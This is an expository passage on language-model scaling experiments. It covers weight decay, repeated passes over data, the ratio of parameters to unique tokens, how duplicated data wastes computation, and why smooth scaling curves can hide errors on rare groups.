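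A rising test error curve can also be misleading. In experiments by Kim and colleagues with 200 million tokens, a weight decay of 0.1 made 1.4 billion parameters look like too many.

Small test runs are more informative if they have the same ratio of parameters to unique tokens as the planned model. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes hardly changes with model size when this ratio is fixed, and Kim and colleagues found the same, with about 16 passes and a weight decay of about 0.8. That weight decay may not be general, because Baron and colleagues used a different optimiser and fitted a rule in which the best weight decay falls by about 28% each time model and data both double.

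A developer also needs to know how many of the tokens are new, because adding copies to a dataset is not equivalent to adding new text. The experiments with partial repetition show that copies in a tenth of the data can waste a third of the computation. Finally, a scaling curve averages error over test text that resembles the training text, so it can fall smoothly while errors on rare groups or on a different kind of text increase.
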